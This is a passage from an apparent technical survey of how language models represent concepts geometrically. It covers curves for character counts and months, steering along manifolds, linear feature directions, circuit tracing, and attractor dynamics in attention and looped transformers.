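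The hidden variables in real text are unknown, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a known one to generated text. As Google's Gemma-2-2B generated about 100 million tokens, Jerpelea shifted its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text learned to track the variable. A linear read-out of its activations matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A second transformer, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the signal comes from recognising the directions and only a little from knowing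 the ring.

Jerpelea separately asked how the eight states themselves are arranged in activation space. Their average activations formed a ring in the right order. But activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and these traces alone would produce a ring. When he used only the text before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A more targeted search still found a circular pattern that explained 38% of the variance, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The ring is therefore real but a minor feature of the geometry, and a plot of the main directions for the full text would have shown a ring because of the traces left by previous states.

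Such shapes are harder to find when they have not been planted. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of learned features whose activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, and picked 13 for closer tests. In five of them, the position inside the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed according to the figures in the results table, though the table's caption counts one that did. Only one of the five also steered the model's text, with a score of 0.42 against 0.36 for the best random group. Its corners seem to stand for third-, first- and second-person text, but an automatic judge could not recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text. The evidence is thin, and Levinson calls it preliminary.

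### Counting characters in a line

The most complete case is line breaking. Much text on the internet has lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model has to predict where the lines break, although it receives only tokens and no column positions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters, the current one has reached 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". That word doesn't fit, so the model should predict a line break.

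The model first needs the count. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, something like a helix. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Six directions capture 95% of the variation among the averages, but the count alone locates any point on the curve. Ten learned features, each active over its own range of counts, mark positions along the curve, so a researcher can describe the same object as a curve or as a family of features.

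A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart. A straight line would work poorly because, to keep 150 counts distinguishable, the activation for 150 would have to be far longer than the one for 1, and normalisation before each part of the network removes differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions.

Several attention heads build the curve. Each head in the first layer estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects the estimate if recent tokens are unusually long or short. The output of one head lies nearly on a straight ray. The outputs of five heads add up to a curve that predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Including heads from the next layer, for a total of eleven, raises the R² to 0.97.

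Next the model compares the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at each line-break token. What a single head does here is easiest to see on a circle. Put count i at angle iθ and width k at angle kθ. If the head turns the counts by a further angle δ, the dot product of the two vectors is

cos((k − i)θ − δ)

The dot product peaks when k − i = δ/θ, which means that a fixed number of characters remain, whatever the line width. If counts and widths lay on a straight line, the dot product would only grow as either number grew, and it would not mark the approaching edge. Claude 3.5 Haiku has heads that do this with the real curves. Before the twist, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors never exceeds about 0.25. Afterwards it is close to 1 where the width is slightly larger than the count, and the head then attends strongly to the previous line break.

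One such head cannot measure the remaining space, because its output is much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum traces a curve on which each distance has a distinct position. Late in the network, the remaining space and the length of the expected next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary ranks a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

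Gurnee and colleagues checked with three interventions that the model uses these shapes:

- They deleted the part of the activation that lies in the subspace of the count curve. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere.
- In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, within the six dimensions of the curve only. This was enough to switch the line break on or off. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining.
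- They inserted "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, without altering the length of the line. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended partly to the "@@", and the model stopped predicting the break. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

This is strong evidence for computation on curves, at least in this task. The heads shift one curve against another and have to keep neighbouring counts distinct, which is nearly the opposite of settling. But the interventions only moved activations from one point on the curve to another, so they don't show whether the curve as a whole attracts nearby activations.

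### Why months form a circle

Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models place the days of the week and the months on circles. A circle suits questions such as "What is four months after November?" because adding months is a rotation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from word counts. This addresses how the circle arises, which its usefulness alone does not explain.

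They start with word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that learns one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. Such a model in effect factorises a table with the entries

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the words separately. The coordinates of a word come from the table's leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

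Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so that March and May behave like August and October. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the row above it, shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of every such table are sines and cosines. Month m therefore gets the coordinates

a₁cos(2πm/12), a₁sin(2πm/12), a₂cos(4πm/12), a₂sin(4πm/12), …

The first pair traces a circle, and the later pairs add ripples to it. If the association between months fades exponentially with the interval, aₙ is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ is the range of the association in half-years. At σ = 1, the second and third pairs are about one half and one third the size of the first, so the circle dominates. Sequences that do not wrap around, such as years of history, give an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings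 trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, as long as the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. The use of many other words also varies with the time of year, and their statistics are enough to arrange the months in a circle.

This complicates the attractor account. A word embedding has no layers, so no dynamics across layers could have pulled the months onto their circle. Finding the same circle in a transformer is therefore not evidence that its layers pull activations toward an attractor.

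Other explanations of such curves overlap with this one. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes that the cosine similarity between activations encodes how close two values of a concept are, and its curves for colours, dates and years also have ripples. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples to crowding. If each of 150 vectors should resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to the rest, the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the leading eigenvectors, which are again sines and cosines. They got the same shape from a simulation in which points on a sphere attract their neighbours and repel all others until they come to rest. However, this settling models how the arrangement could form, which in a network would happen during training.

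In *Semantic Phonons*, Bongartz extends the mathematics to open-ended scales, such as "terrible" to "excellent". The first two coordinates of such a scale should satisfy y = 2x² − 1, a parabola. Early tests in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B fit the parabola, though the words do not always fall along it in the expected order.

### Steering along a curve

Statistics can explain why a circle exists without showing that the model computes with it. One way to test whether it does is to move an activation along the circle and watch the output. Researchers usually steer a model by adding a vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. If the weekdays lie on a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the circle's interior, where natural activations are rare.

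Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages and a second curve through the model's output probabilities. Then they replaced the activation with 50 successive points along the first curve, or along a straight line between the same endpoints, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve. They did the same for months, letters and people's ages.

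| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Same, straight line | Straying of outputs when steered along the curve | Same, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved the prediction through the days in order. Steering along a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on average. Part of the curve's advantage comes from its construction, because it passes through the average activation for every day in between, and putting in the average for Tuesday ought to make the model answer "Tuesday". Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a reverse test that is less open to this objection. They chose a path through the output probabilities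 and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 against 0.24.

The method also worked in a case where the shape could not have come from training statistics. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model the sequence of words from a long random walk over the grid. The average activations for the words formed a curved sheet. Moving along one of the sheet's two coordinates changed the predicted row or column and left the other nearly fixed.

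Outside language, they trained a small video model on a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line blurred the car or made it jump to another spot, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly uphill. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* uses this example to argue more broadly that geometric shapes are the data structures of neural networks and that methods which look for single directions "shatter" them. In one case, a curve of rhyming words was split into about twenty features, with labels as unrelated as human evolution and legal parties.

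The demonstrations so far have been done under favourable conditions. In the language tasks, the researchers already knew the order of the values, and the model's next token directly named the value they were steering. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether refusal, flattery or persuasion has this kind of geometry, and how to find it when the coordinates aren't known in advance.

The straight-line runs give mixed evidence for the attractor account. Separate basins would produce the sudden jumps between days. But if the remaining layers pulled stray activations back to a stable state, the middle of a straight path should still yield some day of the week. Instead, in some runs, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single value of the concept. The runs altered activations at layer 28 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, which left few layers to pull them back. The same experiment at layer 10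 would be a fairer test.

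## The view that directions and circuits do the work

Shared vectors can explain why prompts about Harry Potter end up near one another, without basins or curves. As the earlier "wizard" example showed, adding the same vector to two activations makes them point in similar directions without any contraction. If every property of a prompt adds its own vector, prompts that share most of their properties will form a cluster. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this reasoning to explain why a model places different cats in one region. They all score high on "furriness", "pointy-earedness" and many other features.

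On this third account, the overall shape of the activations is a by-product. Each feature direction represents one concept or property, and circuits use these features to predict the next token. A circuit is a chain of components that read some features and write others.

### Features as directions

Researchers call the first half of this account the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and trace the rise to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) puts the idea as an equation, which for an activation x amounts to

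x = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_M v_M

Each v is a feature direction and each z is the strength of the matching feature, which is never negative. On any one input, at most K of the M strengths are above zero. A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of x with a suitable vector, and a researcher can strengthen the feature by adding more of v. When researchers at Anthropic did this with a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began writing about the bridge.

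The number of features, M, can be larger than the number of dimensions, which is called superposition. Three directions in a plane illustrate this. Place them 120° apart, each with length one, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is on, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and an MLP that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two are on, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. If all three are on, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once.

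More dimensions reduce the interference. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features one layer can store in a form the next can read linearly may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But the interference doesn't vanish. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a steering direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up other features that happen to occur in them.

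*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a theorem on whether the same activations could be split into quite different directions. If the true features occur in every combination, then any alternative set that is efficient, both in its size and in the number of features it uses per input, either matches the true set or needs at least 2K features for some input. The requirement that features occur in every combination is demanding. It fails for features like the months on a circle, because March and September are never fully active together.

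Circles also refute the strong version of the hypothesis, which is that every feature a network uses is a direction. The weak version is that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues complain that nothing can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. They want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a data set. The choice of feature alone can decide the result. In a model trained on Othello moves, linear read-outs distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

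The proofs that training favours linear features cover only the last layer, where the read-out is linear by design. But experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, and nobody has explained why.

### Which components caused the token

A feature that researchers can read from an activation may play no part in the prediction, as with the beliefs in OLMo-2-1B. Circuit tracing studies which features the model uses. The researcher first trains transcoders, networks that imitate each MLP with a small number of active features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model that accepts images and text. The researcher then runs one prompt and freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the choice of active features at their values for that prompt. A stored error term corrects for the transcoders'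 errors.

With these parts frozen, everything left is linear apart from constants. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, explains that the input to any feature is therefore exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, the input embeddings, the errors and a constant. The same holds for logits, so a researcher can draw a graph from the words of the prompt to the predicted token, with a number on every link.

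Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals, and the Texas and capital features together raised the logit for "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

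The best reason to prefer circuits as an explanation of a particular token is that the graph identifies the parts responsible and predicts the effect of replacing one of them. A landscape could describe the two runs as ending in different basins, but it would not show that the model works out the state as an intermediate step, or that changing the state alone would produce "Sacramento".

The method has serious limits, though. It freezes the attention weights, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to "Dallas". Each graph also covers only one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The units are partly a matter of choice, since *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own MLP neurons and groups them afterwards. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that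 sparse autoencoders, the networks researchers most often use to find feature directions, can do worse than simpler linear methods.

### Cells without attractors

The directions account also supports a deflationary argument against its rivals. The last step of a language model is a linear classifier, which divides its input space into regions that each yield a single token, regardless of what the earlier layers did.

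Take the tokens "all" and "the" from the earlier example, give the final vector h two entries, and leave normalisation aside. Let the output vectors be (2, 1) for "all" and (1, 2) for "the". At h = (0.90, 0.61) the logits are 2.41 and 2.12, which gives the familiar gap of 0.29. In general the gap is

g(h) = (2h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ + 2h₂) = h₁ − h₂

so "all" wins everywhere on one side of the line h₁ = h₂. Now take any two points h and h′ on that side, and any t from 0 to 1:

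g(th + (1 − t)h′) = t·g(h) + (1 − t)·g(h′) > 0

If two activations both give "all" a higher logit than some other token, so does every point on the straight line between them. The activations that do this form a half-space, which is therefore convex. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the model predicts "all" where its logit is higher than those of the other V − 1 tokens. This region is the overlap of V − 1 half-spaces, and an overlap of convex regions is convex. Dividing an activation by a positive number can't change the sign of the difference between two logits, so the regions are convex for the unnormalised activation too, provided that the normalisation adds no constant of its own.

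Many different final vectors thus give the same top token, most small pushes leave that token unchanged, and a larger push can flip it abruptly. All three facts hold even for a network with random weights, although they look like signs of basins. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses this partition of the last layer without assuming an attractor. It extends the partition to the most likely next n tokens, whose regions shrink exponentially with n.

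Subtracting 0.1 from the first entry of the example vector lowers the gap from 0.29 to 0.19, and the odds for "all" from 4:3 to about 6:5. Subtracting 0.3 instead makes the gap −0.01, so "the" becomes the top token. The top token changes abruptly, but the probabilities change smoothly. Adding the same amount to both entries leaves the gap unchanged, even though nothing pulls the vector back. So when a researcher pushes an activation at an earlier layer to test for an attractor, the gap has to return to 0.29, and it isn't enough for "all" to remain the top token.

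The output vectors alone determine which cells exist. If a third token had the vector (1.5, 1.5), halfway between the other two, its logit would always be the average of theirs, so it could never be the single highest. *Stolen Probability* (2020) identified this weakness for words whose vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex region that contains them, and found it fairly common in small models. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) later found that such words are possible but rare in practice.

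Settling could erase differences in probability, just as it could erase a character count. Probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33 require a final vector at a particular distance from the boundary. If the layers moved every vector in the "all" cell to one point, the model would give "all" the same probability in every context where it is the most likely token. When several tokens are equally likely, the vector must lie where their cells meet. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) treats the output vectors as the corners of a many-dimensional solid, and shows that a model can express every tie among k tokens only if every k corners share a face.

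However, the deflationary argument covers only the last step. Any network also has a set of activations at an earlier layer that lead to "all", but the layers in between determine the set's size and shape, and it need not be convex. Evidence of unusually wide or well-separated regions in the middle of a trained network would still support the attractor account.

### The objection that the rule is the complicated part

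Physicists often begin with a simple rule and ask what complex patterns it generates. In a reply to Jan K's post on semiotic physics, a commenter named Erik (apparently Erik Jenner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind) objected that a language model's rule for turning a text into its next token is already extremely complicated, and that the resulting dynamics may not be much more complicated than the rule. If so, we should study the inside of the model rather than the trajectories it produces.

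The objection concerns generation dynamics, and it came with the concession that the balance could shift if more of the computation moved from the forward pass into written chains of reasoning. Models that reason at length before they answer have since moved somewhat in that direction.

Supporters of semiotic physics accept the premise. The follow-up *a note on semiotic physics*, by the pseudonymous writer metasemi, contrasts quantum mechanics, where a fairly simple equation acts on a vast state, with a language model, where a vast trained network acts on a small state. Metasemi doesn't expect anyone to find a one-line law for language models.

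But a complicated rule can have simple long-run behaviour. If we add a thousand ripples to the ball's landscape, all too shallow to hold the ball, the formula for V becomes very complicated, but the two wells remain. Thom wanted a theory for cases like this, where nobody can write down the equations. So the objection doesn't count against the existence of attractors, though it does limit what a list of them would explain. Even if we knew that "Austin" has a well, we wouldn't know why a question about Dallas ends there.

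### Disagreements about words

Some of the disagreement between the direction and curve views disappears because the same circle can be described either as a curve or as a set of sparse feature directions. If the twelve months lie 30° apart on a circle and each month counts as a feature direction, the point on the circle halfway between January and February is 0.52 times the January vector plus 0.52 times the February vector. Every point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two neighbouring month vectors, so the circle satisfies the equation for sparse features with M = 12 and K = 2. The ten features that Gurnee and colleagues found along their curve of character counts work in much the same way.

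However, each description can lose information. A list of twelve directions, one for each month, doesn't show that December is next to January unless it includes the angles between the directions. Goodfire, the most outspoken critic of single directions, also holds that researchers can rebuild a curve from the features that split it. Goodfire disputes the narrower claim that a concept has one direction and that distance along it measures the concept's intensity, and the circle of months does refute that claim.

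*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. A linear change of coordinates keeps straight lines straight but can turn a circle into an ellipse. The definition of structural stability also allows changes of coordinates that bend straight lines, though these still preserve basins. A claim about directions and a claim about basins can therefore both be true of the same model.

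### Disagreements that experiments can settle

The accounts part ways when a researcher intervenes in the depth dynamics. The table compares the plainest version of each.

| Intervention at a middle layer | Directions and circuits | Attractors |
|---|---|---|
| Push the activation slightly | the logit gap shifts in proportion to the push | the gap returns almost to its old value |
| Add two feature directions at once | their effects on the logits add up | the activation settles in one state or the other |
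| Replace one feature in a traced circuit | the links in the graph predict the new token | the new token depends on which basin the activation lands in |

Recovery from a small push would not refute the directions account in general. In the three-feature example, the MLP already corrects some errors by erasing small unwanted readings, and a model could protect its feature directions in the same way. The better test is whether recovery depends on the direction of the push.

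A dynamical description could be useful for studying large pushes. A traced circuit holds only while the parts frozen during tracing would have stayed the same. The graph no longer applies once a push is large enough to redirect attention or switch on new features, and the graph doesn't show in advance how large that push is. A dynamical description is meant to give this threshold and the rate at which a disturbance grows from layer to layer. If rates measured on one set of prompts correctly predicted the thresholds on another, the description would provide information that a collection of single-prompt graphs does not.

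## Systems in which attractors are proved or built in

A dynamical description of that kind already exists for some systems closely related to ordinary language models. Mathematicians have proved where the activations end up in simplified versions of attention, and engineers have built language models that repeat the same layers until the activations stop changing. In both cases, the attractors depend on features that ordinary language models lack.

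### Tokens that drift together

Attention gives each token a weighted average of the others, and repeated averaging makes things alike. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, turn this into an equation. They place the tokens on a sphere of radius one, which imitates normalisation, and treat depth as a continuous time t:

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ), where αᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

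Pᵢ removes the component along xᵢ, so the token stays on the sphere. The constant β sets how sharply each token's attention concentrates on the tokens most like it. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity.

For two tokens separated by an angle θ, the equation reduces to dθ/dt = −2α₁₂ sin θ, so the angle shrinks unless the tokens are exactly opposite. At β = 1, two tokens at right angles approach each other at 0.54 radians per unit of time. At β = 10, they approach about 6,000 times more slowly, but two tokens 20° apart still approach each other at 0.24 radians per unit of time. Sharp attention (large β) therefore quickly gathers nearby tokens into clusters, which then barely move.

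In three or more dimensions, at any β and from almost every starting arrangement, all the tokens provably converge to a single point. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens and the tokens start at random positions, the convergence is exponential, even with arbitrary query and key matrices. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* that several separate clusters can persist for an exponentially long time before the tokens converge. These clusters are metastable, and the only attracting states are those in which all the tokens coincide.

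In GPT-type models a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so under this equation the first token never moves and all the others eventually converge to it. That final state would be useless for prediction, because the model computes its prediction from the last token, which would then contain only the first word. But the clusters that form earlier last much longer than they take to form. In a simulation in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, and these hardly moved until at least time 500. If real models use this mechanism, they must do so during this metastable phase, before the clusters merge.

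The theorems also concern the tokens within one prompt, whereas in the attractor account, different prompts with similar meanings converge. If we rotate every token of a prompt by 5°, the final point rotates by 5° too, so the equation doesn't pull the prompt as a whole back to where it was.

### Which assumptions matter

The single-point theorems assume shared weights across layers, no MLPs, unlimited depth and a value matrix equal to the identity. Reversing the sign of this matrix makes two tokens move apart until they are opposite each other. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, showed more generally that, with fixed weights, the eigenvalues of the value matrix determine what kind of shape the tokens approach. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, finds that common ways of normalising activations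 change how fast the tokens contract. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) allows attention to change with time, and compares a token to a ball on a hill whose summit moves. Metastable groups can still form, though the paper's main example has only one number per token.

A few trained models do share weights between layers, including ALBERT XLarge v2, which fills in missing words. Geshkovski and colleagues ran it on a paragraph from Wikipedia and recorded the dot product of every pair of tokens. Over its 24 layers, the tokens clustered, with more and more pairs approaching the maximum of 1. Running the same layer 48 times strengthened the clustering. The result comes from one prompt in one model, but it shows clustering in a model with MLPs and several attention heads, which the theorems leave out.

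In a pure attention network, each layer replaces the activations with averages instead of adding to them. Yihe Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that the matrix of activations in such a network loses rank at a doubly exponential rate, approaching one identical vector for every token. For example, if each layer cubed the remaining difference between tokens, a difference of 0.5 would fall to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. They found that residual connections and MLPs, which ordinary language models have, counteract this collapse.

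Farid measured how far GPT-2 follows the idealised equation. He scaled each token's activation to length one, averaged these over the prompt and took the length of the average, which is 1 if all the activations point the same way. Over 20 prompts, this length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 across the 12 layers of a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

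The random copy's tokens align even though it has MLPs, residual connections and different weights in each layer, so something learned in training must keep the trained model's alignment roughly level. The trained model's tokens point in similar directions from the start. Under the idealised equation they would probably merge, because any set of tokens that starts within one half of the sphere does.

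However, a steady alignment of about 0.81 is hard to interpret. If every activation consists of one shared vector plus an individual part at right angles to it, then at an alignment of 0.81 the individual part would still be 0.59 times as long as the whole activation, so tokens could still differ substantially. Alignment can also stay level while the individual parts converge and new differences appear elsewhere. Subtracting the average activation before comparing tokens would be a better test.

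### Attention as one step of retrieval

A Hopfield network is a memory whose stored patterns are attractors, so that it can start from a damaged pattern and settle into the nearest stored one. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that attention has the same formula as one step of a modern version of this network. Let the stored patterns be k₁, …, k_N, let the current state be q, and define an energy

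E(q) = ½‖q‖² − (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·q)

The energy is low when q resembles a stored pattern. Its slope is q − Σⱼ pⱼkⱼ, where the weights pⱼ are the softmax of the scores β kⱼ·q. A downhill step of size one therefore gives

q_new = q − ∇E(q) = Σⱼ pⱼkⱼ

This update is attention with q as the query, the patterns as both keys and values, and β equal to 1/√dₖ. Each step lowers the energy by at least ½‖q_new − q‖², so the network can't cycle between states.

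Suppose a network stores two patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 8, and starts from the damaged pattern (0.6, 0.4). The first step leads to (0.83, 0.17), the second to (0.995, 0.005), and the third almost reaches the attractor beside (1, 0). At β = 1, the same start leads to (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two memories. In this example, the network has two attractors only if β is above 2. At exactly 2, the system is not structurally stable, because a small increase in β splits its single well into two, as with x⁴/4 earlier.

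A transformer layer takes only one such step. If β is 40, one step from (0.6, 0.4) gets within 0.0004 of (1, 0) in each coordinate, so a sharply focused head can retrieve a pattern almost completely. If β is 8, the step only reaches (0.83, 0.17). The next layer has its own matrices, and its keys come from activations that have changed, so it takes a first step on a different energy landscape rather than a second step towards the same pattern. A step that lowers the next layer's energy may raise the previous layer's.

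The values also differ from the keys. If we swap the two values in the example, so that a match with (1, 0) returns (0, 1) and vice versa, repeated steps alternate between the two patterns forever. Finally, a transformer adds the result to the residual stream instead of replacing the old state with it. The keys belong to the prompt's tokens, so even a perfect retrieval only copies information from the prompt, and a stored pattern is quite different from a stable state for "Austin".

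*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) shows how much the rest of the network changes the dynamics. Jones gives a model a fixed prompt and one extra input vector, x. At each step, the new x is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. Without the transformer between input and output, this loop is exactly a modern Hopfield update with the vocabulary as its memory, so it cannot cycle.

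Jones proved that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, when steered by adding a vector at a middle layer, has an attracting orbit that repeats every eight steps. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on rounding errors. Jones also proved that attracting orbits of periods two and three coexist at another setting, so the starting vector can determine which orbit the system settles into. In one region of temperatures and steering strengths, 30% of the settings met a numerical test for chaos.

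These attractors are proved for a real language model's weights, but for an unusual process in which the prompt never grows and the model reads a blend of tokens instead of one sampled token. The results also show that we can infer little about a whole transformer from an energy function for one part of it.

The clustering proofs use an energy that rises as the tokens align. Such energy arguments usually require symmetric weight matrices and a single attention head. In 2025 Tomihari and Karakida dropped these requirements and analysed the Jacobians of self-attention applied repeatedly. They found that normalisation suppresses oscillation, and that good performance was associated with Lyapunov exponents near zero, where small differences neither grow nor shrink much on average. This suggests that a network may not need strong attraction to perform well.

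### The "semantic collapse" theorem

*How to Tame Your LLM* (Wyss, 2025) makes the broadest claim of this kind. It models a language model as a smooth map T on a bounded space of states and concludes that the space "collapses" into finitely many basins of meaning. The proof uses the transfer operator P, which takes any measurement f of the state to its value one step later, Pf(s) = f(T(s)). If only a few of P's eigenvalues are large, only a few patterns persist.

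Wyss calls the assumptions mild. They include a bounded state space, a smooth map and a long-run distribution μ that the map leaves unchanged. But Wyss also assumes that P is compact, with eigenvalues that shrink to zero. Compactness means, roughly, that P nearly erases all but finitely many independent patterns, so this assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

The assumption is even stronger in the deterministic case, which the main proof treats. Because T leaves μ unchanged, f and Pf have the same average square under μ, so P never shrinks a pattern. Such an operator can be compact only if there are finitely many independent patterns, which means that μ is concentrated on a finite set of states. The compactness assumption therefore already implies the finite list that the theorem is supposed to derive.

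Random sampling can make P compact, because noise blurs fine distinctions. Wyss's worked example adds smooth Gaussian noise to the logits. Ordinary sampling instead picks one token from a finite vocabulary, so the next state is one of finitely many separate points, and compactness would have to be proved for that case. Wyss also assumes that the random process is ergodic, so that almost every long run visits every region with positive long-run probability. Under that assumption, a trajectory can't stay in one basin forever, so the basins are at best metastable.

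Compactness doesn't determine the number of basins either. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, nine exceed 0.1 and 99 exceed 0.01, so the number of "meanings" depends on the cutoff. A gap in the eigenvalues would determine the number, but a compact operator need not have one. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to expect attractors in an ordinary language model.

### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

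A looped language model reuses a block of layers. It turns the prompt into a representation e, and then repeatedly updates a state h:

hₜ₊₁ = R(hₜ, e)

Because R stays the same, a fixed point is well defined as a state h* for which R(h*, e) = h*. A few separate layers usually come before and after the loop.

This design also avoids the problem, described earlier, that a map which contracts everywhere sends every input to the same point. An example is hₜ₊₁ = 0.5hₜ + e, where e represents the prompt. For a given prompt, the distance between any two starting states halves at each step, and both converge to 2e. A prompt with a different e has a different fixed point. Each prompt has only one basin, so the model needs no boundaries between basins. But related prompts don't have to converge to the same point, since in this example their fixed points are twice as far apart as their representations.

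If the model read e only at the start, the rule would be hₜ₊₁ = 0.5hₜ, and every prompt would end at zero. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) therefore supplies the prompt's representation at every loop and starts the state from random noise. Together, these choices make the model more likely to compute a fixed point that depends on the prompt instead of counting its loops.

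### Training a model to settle

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) builds the fixed point into training. In its Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer produces an initial output vector y₀, and a smaller transformer refines it by yₜ₊₁ = R(yₜ, y₀). A numerical solver searches for the fixed point y* and stops when the remaining change is small enough. The model then computes its prediction from y*.

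Training would normally require the memory of every loop, but a fixed point makes this unnecessary. Differentiating y* = R(y*, y₀) with respect to the weights θ gives

∂y*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂R/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian of R at the fixed point and, to keep the formula short, y₀ is held constant. Only the last state matters, however many steps the solver took. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad simplify further in most of their language models by replacing the inverse with the identity. In a test with 60 million weights, the exact calculation improved perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and used 4.8 times the memory. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

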